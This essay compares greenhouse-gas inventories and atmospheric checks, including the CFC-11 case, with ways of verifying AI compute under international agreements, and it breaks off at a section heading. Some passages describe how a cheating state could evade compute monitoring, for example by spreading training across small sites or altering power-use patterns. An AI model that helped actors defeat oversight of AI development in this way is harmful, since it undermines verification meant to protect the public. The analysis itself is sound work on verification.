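# Where greenhouse-gas accounting fails as a model for verifying AI development

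## How does emissions accounting work, and why has it been proposed as a model for AI?

Emissions accounting is the measurement, reporting and review of greenhouse-gas emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, governments estimate how much carbon dioxide, methane and other warming gases their territory emits each year, report the estimates in a common format, and answer outside experts' questions about them. There are no surprise inspections or fines, but the process gives negotiators a shared set of figures to argue from.

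Some writers on AI governance want to treat computing power in a similar way. Large AI systems run on many specialised chips, which are physical objects that people can count. A count seems a firmer basis for a rule than an argument over what a model might one day do. How well the comparison holds depends partly on where emissions figures come from, and those figures involve much less measurement than the name suggests.

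### From a tonne of coal to a national total

A national inventory is a country's yearly estimate of its emissions and removals, by source and by gas. (Removals are what forests and soils take back out of the air.) The people who compile it mostly count the activity that causes the gas, then multiply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that writes the methods, explains them in a short primer, and the basic equation in IPCC (2008) is:

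emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data is the amount of an emitting activity, such as tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the amount emitted per unit of that activity.

Take a power plant that burns a million tonnes of ordinary hard coal in a year. Default values for the sum appear in the energy volume of the panel's guidelines, where Garg, Kazunari and Pulles (2006), in *Introduction*, put the heat in a thousand tonnes of such coal at 25.8 terajoules and the carbon dioxide per terajoule at 94,600 kilograms. So:

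1,000 (thousand tonnes) × 25.8 × 94,600 ≈ 2.44 billion kg, or 2.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

The carbon dioxide weighs more than twice as much as the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms when the coal burns.

The method works because 99 to 100 per cent of the carbon in a fuel usually oxidises when it burns, so carbon dioxide emissions depend on the fuel's carbon content and hardly at all on the boiler's design. Garg and colleagues think continuously monitoring flue gas for carbon dioxide alone is generally not worth the cost. The energy content of coal is less certain. Their 95 per cent range for the heat in a thousand tonnes of coal runs from 19.9 to 30.5 terajoules, while their range for carbon dioxide per terajoule is only about 5 per cent either way. A country that has analysed its own coal can replace the defaults with national values (tier 2 in the guidelines),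 and one with good plant-level data or detailed models can use those instead (tier 3). Methane and nitrous oxide are harder to estimate because they depend on the combustion technology and how well it is maintained.

For fuel, the activity data usually come from national energy statistics. Statisticians count the supply of each fuel and the demand for it separately. The two totals rarely agree, so Garg and colleagues advise compilers to treat a gap of exactly zero as suspect. The International Energy Agency and the United Nations also publish energy figures for most of the world, but they collect them through questionnaires sent to the same governments.

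Compilers then add up the estimates, starting with sub-categories such as cars, because accurate estimates are only possible at that level. They combine these into categories such as transport, and then into sectors: energy, industry, agriculture and land use, and waste. They convert the different gases to one scale using agreed values for the warming each gas causes over a hundred years. The result is a national total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which anyone with the tables can trace back to the original figures, such as those for coal.

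### What happens to the report

The parties to the Paris Agreement adopted the detailed rules in December 2018, under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Every two years, each country submits a biennial transparency report covering its emissions inventory and its progress towards its own climate target. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a discussion paper from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), counts 88 reports by that date and 100 by early April 2025, out of nearly 200 parties to the treaty.

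An inventory consists of a document that explains the methods and a set of common reporting tables. The tables cover seven gases and, for countries that claim no special allowance, every year since 1990. Where a country has no number to enter, it must enter a code that gives the reason. "NO" means that the activity does not occur there, "NE" that nobody has estimated the figure, "IE" that the figure is included elsewhere in the tables, and "C" that it is confidential. A country may use "NE" for a source it considers too small to matter only if the source's likely emissions are below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower, and everything it skips on that ground adds up to less than 0.1 per cent of the national total. These limits are doubled for developing countries that need more room.

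This is a rather good piece of design. An honest gap becomes a visible gap, and a reviewer can ask about it.

The convention's secretariat picks each review team from a roster of experts. Governments and some intergovernmental bodies nominate these experts, who must first complete a training course. Two lead reviewers head the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team sends the country preliminary questions, then spends a week reviewing the country's report. It may work remotely, in one central place, or in the country concerned, but a visit requires that country's consent. At the end of the week, the team hands over draft findings. The country then comments on a draft review report, the team finishes it, and the secretariat publishes it online. The whole process is meant to take no more than twelve months.

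Reviewers can request additional information before and during the review week, including where an emission factor came from, why a method changed and why a category is missing. The country must make every reasonable effort to answer. Reviewers can still see material that the country marks as confidential, but they may not make it public.

*Technical Details*, a plain-language guide from the World Resources Institute (WRI), lists what reviewers may not do. They may not make political judgements or assess whether a country's climate target, domestic policies or support for poorer countries are adequate. When a developing country claims an allowance the rules make for limited capacity, reviewers may not question whether the country needs it.

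All this follows from a principle in the rules that review should be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. A reviewer who finds a fault can issue nothing stronger than a "recommendation" if the rule was binding, or an "encouragement" if it was not. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026), written for reviewers, gives an example. Most countries must report data no more than two years old, but a developing country may claim an extra year. If a country that claims the extra year submits data that are four years old, the team recommends an improvement. If the data are three years old, the team makes no comment. Where the allowance makes a requirement optional, as it does for projections of future emissions, a country can omit the projections entirely and receive an encouragement to supply them.

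After the expert review, other governments may put written questions to the country and then ask more at an open session. The country may reply that a question falls outside the scope of the exercise. If a country sends no report within twelve months of the due date, the secretariat still makes arrangements for it to take part in the session, "in consultation" with it. The Paris Agreement also has a committee on implementation and compliance, but UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* describes that body too as facilitative and non-adversarial. Governments will have a chance to revise the transparency rules at the first official review, which must happen by 2028, according to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026).

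Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting the party that makes it. Technical expert review mostly falls short of that. The review team checks whether a country's report is complete, consistent and faithful to the method, and nearly everything the team reads comes from that country. Scientists can compare some inventories with atmospheric measurements, but they do so outside the review.

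Much of the argument about AI borrows from carbon markets, which cap the emissions of a group of companies and make each company hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026) examines how Quebec, Alberta, China and the European Union check reported emissions. It finds that in a reliable system, legislation names the companies covered, specifies how they must measure and report, and sets penalties. Regulators either recheck the reports themselves or rely largely on accredited outside verifiers. Not all emissions accounting is enforced this way. Where it is, a state has authority over the companies, or in Europe a union of states with common law. No one has that authority over sovereign countries, so a proposal that models an international AI regime on carbon markets has to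 find a substitute.

### What there is to count in AI

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers set those numbers by passing huge amounts of data through specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in a process called a training run. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both happen in data centres, buildings that may hold tens of thousands of chips along with the power and cooling they need. "Compute" means both the computation used to build or run AI systems and the chips that supply it.

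The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the number of such operations that went into training it. A rough estimate takes one line, like the coal. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Then:

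30,000 × 8,640,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

Counting the computing operations used in AI development is similar to calculating emissions from the amount of coal burned, but it stops at the activity data. There is no agreed factor for converting 10^26 operations into an amount of danger.

Lawmakers still use training compute to set compute thresholds, the amounts above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, which the imaginary run above would just exceed. The thresholds in these laws determine who has to do the paperwork and testing but don't limit how much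 compute anyone may use, so they are closer to a reporting threshold for factories than to a cap on emissions.

A verifier might want to check several kinds of claims about AI development. A company might state that a data centre holds 20,000 chips of a certain type, or that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. These are quantities, which an inventory could easily record. The company might also claim that a cluster was used all summer to serve customers and not to train any model, or that the model it released is the one its testers examined. A government might declare that it has no data centres beyond those on its list. An inventory has no obvious place for these last three claims, although a treaty on AI could well depend on them.

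### The case for the comparison

The fullest statement of the analogy is Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026. He thinks AI governance is stuck where climate policy was before carbon markets, with many national strategies and voluntary commitments but unchanged incentives. After the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, it issued too many permits, prices crashed and critics wrote the scheme off. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph says the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47 per cent, though he does not separate the scheme's effect from other changes in European industry and energy over those twenty years. He argues that the market was possible because regulators could measure emissions, and that AI has an even better quantity to measure in compute, which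 is already "metered, logged and billed". Cloud companies track their customers' use down to the GPU-hour. Because compute is a physical quantity, he argues, outsiders can check compliance with a rule about it without the subjective judgement needed to assess what a model can do.

Christoph builds a permit scheme on this basis. A regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signals of capability. It then caps the total compute available for such runs in a given period. Developers obtain permits, partly through auctions, and may trade them. The number of permits a developer needs depends on the size of its run and on a risk multiplier, which reflects independent evaluators' findings about its safeguards and how easily people could misuse the model. Christoph gives no figures, but as an illustration, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits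 for 8 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 1.5. The scheme is designed so that safety work saves a company money.

He relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. He wants to make compliance cheaper than evasion, without anyone having to police every run in real time. The auction money could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have neither, which he says gives poorer countries a reason to join.

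Formally, his multiplier works like an emission factor. Multiplying compute by it gives the obligation, just as multiplying the amount of coal by a factor gives the emissions. But chemistry fixes the factor for coal, while a panel of evaluators would have to set the multiplier by judging capabilities and safeguards, which counting compute was supposed to avoid. His comparison with carbon "measured at the smokestack" is also slightly inaccurate, since most inventories calculate carbon dioxide from fuel use. This correction helps his case, because it means emissions accounting already regulates through a countable input, as he proposes to do for AI. It can do so because of what happens between the input and the harm.

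Christoph acknowledges this weakness. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and a permit system would work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also lists the difficulties of deciding which runs are high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold, and preventing governments from using the monitoring to spy on private research. He answers that banking regulators face similar problems when they set capital requirements by risk, and that an imperfect price is better than none. That seems a fair case for trying the idea within one jurisdiction. He says little about whether it also holds for rival states, beyond suggesting that coalitions could recognise one another's audits.

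A month earlier, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) had proposed the same instrument in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but with different aims. Their system would limit the computation companies use for inference, in order to promote efficiency and access. They argue that only a few companies can afford enough chips to compete, and that the electricity use damages the environment. They estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, their 2025 figure for OpenAI, the total is roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. They round this up to 10^27, about what they expect the largest training runs to need soon. A threshold that counts only training compute would exclude all of this inference.

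They also describe two ways carbon regulators share out free allowances. Under grandfathering, a company receives a fixed fraction of its past emissions, so if it emitted 100 tonnes and the fraction is 0.9, it gets allowances for 90. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on the company's current output, such as tonnes of steel, and on a standard for how cleanly a good firm would make it. To apply these methods to AI, a regulator would need trustworthy records of past compute for grandfathering or of useful output for benchmarking. Either requires much more information than checking whether a single training run passed 10^26 operations.

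The link between AI and carbon is almost literal for Bornstein and Bedi. Queries use electricity and electricity has an emission factor, so they can convert 2.5 billion queries a day into about 350 tons of carbon dioxide. They treat safety mainly as a side benefit, citing the worry that an oligopoly might build a very powerful system that no government could control. Their main example of what pressure on compute can achieve is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that, they argue, got close to the best models at a fraction of the cost while American export controls kept the best chips out of China. That is good news for the environment, but it would worry a safety regulator who relied on a compute threshold, because DeepSeek got more capability out of each operation while the threshold stayed the same.

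Neither proposal spells out what emissions accounting itself needs in order to work, and no clause of the Paris rules lists it. Five conditions can be read off the system as it operates:

1. Outsiders have some view of the emissions that does not pass through the reporting country, because the gases end up in an atmosphere that anyone may sample.
2. The counted quantity tracks the harm, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it.
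3. Countries can publish most of the figures without giving away anything they badly want to keep secret.
4. Reviewers can treat most faults as mistakes or as signs of thin resources, for which advice is a reasonable remedy.
5. An error of a few per cent or a delay of a couple of years does little damage, because warming builds up over decades.

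## Can outsiders observe AI development as they can observe emissions?

Reviewers under the Paris Agreement work mostly from what a country sends them. But outsiders can also check a national inventory against physical facts that the country has much less control over. Fuel that enters its economy has to go somewhere, and the gases it emits end up in air that other people can sample. AI development has a rough counterpart to tracking fuel but none to sampling the air.

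### Following the fuel

The IPCC calls the first check the reference approach. It relies on the conservation of carbon: if a country mines or imports carbon as fuel and neither exports it nor stores it, most of that carbon will reach the atmosphere. Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Approach*, start with this sum for each fuel:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change

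(International bunkers are the fuel that ships and aircraft take on for journeys abroad.)

Suppose a country mines 50 million tonnes of hard coal in a year, imports 20 million, exports 10 million and adds 2 million to its stockpiles. That leaves 58 million tonnes. At the default values used earlier, each tonne yields about 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a total of about 142 million tonnes. If the inventory's figures for power stations, factories and households add up to only 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 13 million tonnes of coal are missing from those figures and need an explanation.

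The reference approach can give a higher figure than the detailed estimate for innocent reasons. Some carbon is used in bitumen for roads or naphtha for plastics instead of being burned, so compilers subtract it. They also subtract coke for blast furnaces, because the inventory counts those emissions under industry. The result should still be slightly above the detailed estimate, since some carbon leaks from pipelines and refineries before anyone burns it. In theory, then, the reference approach sets an upper bound on carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Treanton and colleagues put the usual gap at 5 per cent or less. They want compilers to investigate large gaps, and also small ones that always run in the same direction. Random error is unlikely to explain why supply exceeds recorded demand year after year.

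The check is only partly independent, because the fuel statistics come from the same government as the inventory. Trade figures are harder to manipulate, since the other country in each shipment keeps its own records, but no other country records domestic production. Treanton and colleagues report that experts put the error in fuel data at around 5 per cent either way in countries with good statistics and around 10 per cent elsewhere. Coal that people dig for their own stoves may be missing from the figures. The IPCC uses the method only for carbon dioxide, so it cannot check emissions of methane or the industrial gases.

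### From concentrations to emissions

The second check does not rely on data from the reporting country. Winds mix long-lived gases around the globe, so, according to IPCC (2019), one or a few remote stations can reliably measure how the worldwide amount changes from year to year. To calculate emissions from that change, scientists need to know how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. CFC-11, an industrial chemical once common in insulating foam, lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average. With no new emissions, its concentration would therefore fall by roughly 1.7 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by about 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions must have replaced around half of what the atmosphere destroyed.

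This gives a global total, but finding out where the gas came from takes inverse modelling. Modellers start with a map of assumed emissions, usually an inventory spread over a grid, and use weather data to simulate how the wind would carry those emissions to each measuring station. They then adjust the emissions on the map until the simulated concentrations match the measured ones as closely as the known errors allow.

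Errors in the measurements, the starting map and the simulated winds all carry over into the emissions estimate, and the wind model is usually among the largest sources. Where stations are sparse, the estimate stays close to the starting map because there are few measurements to correct it. Modellers test for this by repeating the calculation with different maps. They also compare several models, as one team did for methane from 28 European countries using 18 stations. The team used the spread between the models to gauge the error and concluded that it needed more stations.

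Britain and Switzerland run such checks every year for the main greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide and publish the results alongside their inventories. British modellers once found that the official figure for HFC-134a, a refrigerant used mainly in car air conditioning, looked too high. The inventory compilers revised their assumptions about cars and refrigerators, which brought the figure closer to the modellers' estimate. Britain had been overstating its own emissions, so a mismatch need not mean that a country is cheating.

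### The CFC-11 case

The best example of what can be learned from measuring the air comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, is also a strong greenhouse gas. The treaty required countries to stop making CFCs by 2010, and they had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes, which would leak out for decades. Scientists expected the leakage to shrink and the concentration in the air to fall at an increasing rate.

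Instead, the fall slowed. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration had dropped by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period and 67,000 in 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

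A change in air circulation could have produced some of the same pattern, but other evidence also suggested that emissions had risen. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in CFC-11 between north and south had grown by half. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain high levels of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in quantity, a link that was absent before 2013. Simulations showed that unusual circulation could account for part of the slowdown, and that the estimated rise in emissions might be too large by as much as half. But no simulation with constant emissions could reproduce the growing difference between the hemispheres.

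The remaining question was whether the gas had a legal source. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but this would explain the figures only if the old stock were leaking twice as fast as it had 15 years before. Some chemical plants make small amounts by accident, but they would normally capture most of it. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

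Hawaii is too far away for measurements there to place the source of the CFC-11 much more precisely than "eastern Asia". Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They simulated the pollution plumes with weather data, as members of the team explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, with most of the increase coming from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody had located the rest when the next round of results was published.

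The plumes could not show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned chemical. Chinese authorities inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and told treaty meetings that they had found some illegal use. A press release carried by idw, a German science news service, reports arrests, seizures and demolished plants, but says the amounts inspectors found were very small compared with what the atmospheric data implied.

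Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions then fell to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about 18,000 below the year before and close to the average for 2008–2012. The total is uncertain by 10,000 tonnes either way but the fall by only 6,000, partly because a wrong figure for the gas's lifetime would shift every year's estimate together. Lower emissions in eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global decline since 2014–2017, give or take 30 percentage points. The drop came before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

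A treaty's official figures showed essentially no production, but air samples pointed to some. Scientists published the discrepancy in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. The stations that mattered were all outside China, so scientists could establish that something was wrong without sending inspectors there, though the first paper came about five years after emissions began to rise.

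Atmospheric measurements record releases well but reveal much less about the activity behind them. The scientists learned far less about how much CFC-11 the factories had made than about how much was released, because most of it probably went into foam, which releases it slowly. Montzka and colleagues could only estimate that unreported production was between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and that foam now holds an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

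### Where atmospheric checks are weak

CFC-11 was a favourable case because it has no natural source, it lasts for decades, and the expected amount of new production was zero. The IPCC considers fluorinated gases, such as the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, especially suitable for inverse modelling for much the same reasons.

Methane comes from wetlands as well as from gas wells and cattle, but its signal is strong enough, and the inventories uncertain enough, for measurements to improve on them. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used measurements at facilities, checked against aircraft data, to estimate that the American oil and gas industry emitted about 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015. This was roughly 60 per cent more than the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory, probably because the official method missed what escapes when equipment malfunctions.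 An inventory multiplies the number of valves and tanks by a typical leak, which doesn't account for a tank with its hatch stuck open, so the total would have been too low even with perfect activity data.

Carbon dioxide, the most important of these gases, is the hardest to check this way at the level of a country. Forests, soils and crops absorb and release huge amounts of it, which makes emissions from burning fossil fuel hard to distinguish. Scientists can partly separate the two by measuring radiocarbon, because fossil fuel is so old that its radiocarbon has decayed away. Even so, the IPCC says that a country's own estimate of its carbon dioxide emissions from fuel is usually more certain than an estimate from inverse modelling.

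This matters less than it might because the reference approach, which is a carbon balance, works for carbon dioxide from fuel. Air samples work best for fluorinated gases and methane. Neither check works well for carbon dioxide from forests and farmland.

The governments that pay for the monitoring stations have control over the evidence, even if the country under scrutiny does not. The CFC-11 papers relied on two global networks, one belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an American government agency, and the other partly funded by NASA. The White House's budget request for 2026 proposed ending funding for NOAA's climate laboratories, including the one that measures CFC-11.

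### What a data centre shows from outside

Outsiders can observe a lot at a large AI site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, favours monitoring compute for much the same reasons as Christoph, and adds that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms and that few companies have them. A big data centre takes many months to build and needs a substation, power lines and rows of cooling equipment. An analyst with satellite pictures can date the construction and estimate from the cooling equipment how much heat the site can remove, and hence how much electricity it can use.

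That leads to an estimate of computing capacity. Take the 30,000 H100 chips from the earlier example. Each can draw up to 700 watts, and it is reasonable to allow as much again for the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. The site then needs about 42 megawatts. Working backwards, an observer who sees 42 megawatts of supply and guesses the type of chip correctly can conclude that the site is capable of at most:

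30,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year

This number is useful, but it doesn't show what the site is computing. The site could complete three training runs above the 10^26 threshold in a year and have time left over. Or it could train nothing and answer around 1.3 billion queries a day. That figure is based on Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of the computation per query and on the generous assumption that the chips work as fast on queries as on training. The site could also analyse drone footage for an army. The buildings, power lines and cooling would look the same for all these uses.

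Emissions accountants don't need to know what the energy was used for. A tonne of coal adds the same carbon dioxide to the air whether the power station supplies a hospital or a tank factory. But a compute threshold for training treats identical operations differently depending on their purpose, so a verifier has to find out what the operations were for.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat locating chips and checking that known chips are not doing a large training run as separate policy goals with different methods. Their test case is two well-resourced governments, each of which may try to cheat.

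A site's power use shows outsiders whether it is busy or idle, which its size does not, and the pattern over time may hint at the kind of work. But Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chip activity from power consumption is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to defeat the method, since an operator can alter the pattern. A verifier with temporary access to the code would no longer be an outsider, but they think this access could make classification feasible by supplying correctly labelled examples to learn from.

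The UN board sounds more optimistic because it lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things that people can verify now or soon. But it has in mind audits, tamper-resistant records and special hardware, which all need the operator's cooperation, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The board says that rivals who don't trust each other would first need more secure hardware and software. It also notes that even a tamper-detecting meter fitted to the chips to record their energy use and communication could not confirm what they were computing.

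Computation is even harder to observe from outside after it ends. The electricity has become heat, and heat from training is no different from any other heat. The chips are running other jobs. The finished model is a set of files that the developer can copy to a few drives and hide, and any logs belong to the operator. If the developer releases the model, outsiders can test it and guess how much compute went into it, but a developer with something to hide would presumably not release it.

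A hidden training run also doesn't add to any shared global total where it would show up as an excess. Montzka and colleagues could start with a global CFC-11 figure that was too high and work back towards the provinces responsible. Outsiders in that case measured the release well but could hardly measure production. With AI, they may be able to estimate productive capacity quite well while learning almost nothing about what that capacity produced.

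### Chips as a carbon balance

The closest equivalent to the reference approach would be a balance of chips. The AI chips a country makes and imports, minus those it exports and scraps, should equal the number in its data centres. If inspectors can find only 80,000 of an expected 100,000, the rest may be at an undeclared site or may have been smuggled abroad. In one respect this should work better than it does for coal, because chip production is concentrated. The UN board says that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so there is no equivalent of villagers mining their own coal.

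Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites train one model. Today's largest clusters are easy to spot because nobody has much reason to hide them. Under an agreement that banned large runs, a cheating government could spread the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. On the assumptions above, each site would need 7 megawatts, which is not much for a factory or an ordinary data centre. Splitting CFC-11 production among many small plants would have made the plants harder to find, but the gas would still have been detectable in the atmosphere.

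A chip balance still only puts an upper limit on computing capacity. Coal burns once, so you can roughly estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from coal by how much it has used. A chip performs new operations every second for years, so counting chips shows the most work they could do in a given period, but not which work they did. A chip's location doesn't identify its user either because, as the UN board points out, a developer can rent computing capacity in another country.

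Scher and Thiergart suggest what they call compute accounting to determine how chip capacity is used. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. If the verified jobs take up enough of the available chip-hours, too few are left for a prohibited run. This resembles the reference approach, with chip-hours in place of fuel. The verifier compares supply with recorded uses, and somebody has to account for any unexplained remainder. An outsider with good chip records could estimate the supply, but the verifier has to rely on the operator's register and whatever access the operator's government allows to determine the uses. That access may be very limited if opening a data centre would expose commercial or military secrets.

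## Does compute track risk as a tonne of carbon dioxide tracks warming?

Even if every operator kept an honest register and a verifier learned exactly how many operations went into each model, this would help with safety only if the number of operations were regularly related to the danger. For carbon dioxide, the relation between quantity and harm is unusually simple.

### From tonnes to degrees

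The IPCC found in its sixth assessment that global warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which implies roughly 1.1 °C of warming. The coal plant that emits 2.44 million tonnes a year adds about a millionth of a degree annually. A cement works on another continent with the same emissions adds the same amount, and because warming depends on the cumulative total, it hardly matters which emits first.

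The top of the IPCC's range is more than twice the bottom, so nobody knows very precisely how much a tonne heats the planet. But the error is the same for every tonne. If the true figure were 0.6 °C, every country's estimated contribution to warming would go up by a third and its share of the total would stay the same.

The link between tonnes and warming is less simple for other gases. Methane, for example, warms strongly but mostly disappears from the air within a couple of decades. The Paris tables count a tonne of it as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming over a hundred years, but the figure would be about three times as high over twenty years. The IPCC notes that the choice of period affects when emissions add up to net zero. These conversion factors are therefore partly conventions, though every country uses the same ones.

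Damage also rises faster than temperature. The IPCC finds that the chance of very harmful surprises, such as a sharp increase in Antarctic melting, grows as the world warms. Economists often assume that damage rises with the square of temperature, which would make the second degree of warming three times as harmful as the first. A tonne emitted now would then do more damage than one emitted in 1900. But at any given moment, an extra tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, which is enough for an accounting system to work.

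### From operations to capability

There are more steps between compute and risk than between carbon dioxide and warming. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that training compute correlates with a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next fragment of text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Although they defend its use, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

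The link from compute to loss has the best evidence behind it. Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a well-known one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a larger N or D requires more FLOP.

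Returns to compute diminish steeply. If a developer balances model size (N) and training data (D) well, the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the irreducible loss E, falls as a small power of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while Hoffmann's team had found 0.154. At those values, ten times the compute removes only 19 to 30 per cent of the avoidable loss.

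*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper assumes that, among models built to the same recipe, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. At its average slope, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

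Because of the logarithm, the gain from a given amount of compute depends on the size of the run it is added to. Adding 10^25 FLOP to a run of 10^24 raises the model's score by about 0.40 points, but adding it to a run of 10^26 raises the score by less than 0.02. One company that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a single model gets a better model than any of ten companies that use 10^25 each, though the total is the same. A country can therefore add up its tonnes of carbon dioxide to learn its contribution to warming, but its total FLOP would be a better guide to its electricity use than to what its models can do.

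Individual skills improve less regularly with compute than average performance does. Heim and Koessler note that some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and that larger models do worse on some tasks, at least until they become larger still.

### The same capability gets cheaper

Scaling laws describe training with a fixed recipe, but developers keep improving the recipe. This raises algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26/g² two years later. The table shows this decline for three values of g, starting from the earlier example of 30,000 H100 chips running for 100 days.

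| g | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for 100 days | Time until the capability needs only 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3,300 | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | about 830 | 15 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120 | 10 months |

At the fastest of these rates, a run that once needed a 42-megawatt site would fit on fifteen servers two years later. Scher and Thiergart make a similar calculation with g at 3 and add that the amount of computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. They conclude that monitoring must either cover more and more compute over time or cover a great deal from the start.

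*The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, separates two problems. Dangerous runs will fall below the threshold on clusters that inspectors already watch, and the authorities can respond by lowering it. But dangerous runs will also start to fit on clusters too small for anyone to watch. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and regulating compute would be hopeless. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would need no more than that in about nine and a half years if g is 3, or in under four if g is 16. That is a very long extrapolation, and there are reasons to doubt it.

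Compute has no fixed equivalent of coal's emission factor, because the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP changes every year. Experts disagree widely about how much it changes.

### Why the estimates of g disagree

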